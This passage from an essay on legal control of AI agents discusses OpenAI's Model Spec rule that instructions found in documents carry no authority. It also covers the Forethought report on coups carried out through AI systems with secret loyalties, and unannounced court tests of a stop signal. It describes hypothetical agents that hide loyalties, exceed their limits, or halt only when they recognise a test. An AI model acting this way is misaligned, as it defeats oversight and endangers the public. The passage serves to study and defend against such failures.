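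OpenAI takes a more rule-like approach in its Model Spec. The December 2025 edition ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers, then those from users. OpenAI forbids the model to engage in illegal activity, but also tells it not to enforce the law on its own initiative, for example by reporting people. By default, the model must treat instructions it finds in documents, web pages and tool results as information with no authority. This protects it against forgeries, but also means that a genuine court order in a file would not bind the model as a command. To comply, the model would have to recognise that continuing was now illegal.

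OpenAI also expects an agent to stay within the scope its user has agreed to. A court order barring an agent from certain computers limits its scope in a similar way. An agent that exceeds its developer's limits may also exceed a court's, which is another reason to put the mechanism for stopping it outside the model.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned of a more deliberate failure. A leader or developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they followed the rules until the moment of a coup. The three recommended that developers and governments write a ban on helping with coups into the rules for models and government contracts. They also recommended audits for hidden loyalties, strong security against tampering, and access to the most powerful systems for several independent groups, so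 that no small group had sole access.

A court could also run its own test of the stop signal during real operations. If a clerk sent the signal to 300 randomly chosen copies of an agent and all of them halted, she could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one copy in a hundred would ignore it. The test should be unannounced and look exactly like a real order, because an agent with a secret loyalty would have good reason to halt if it recognised the test.
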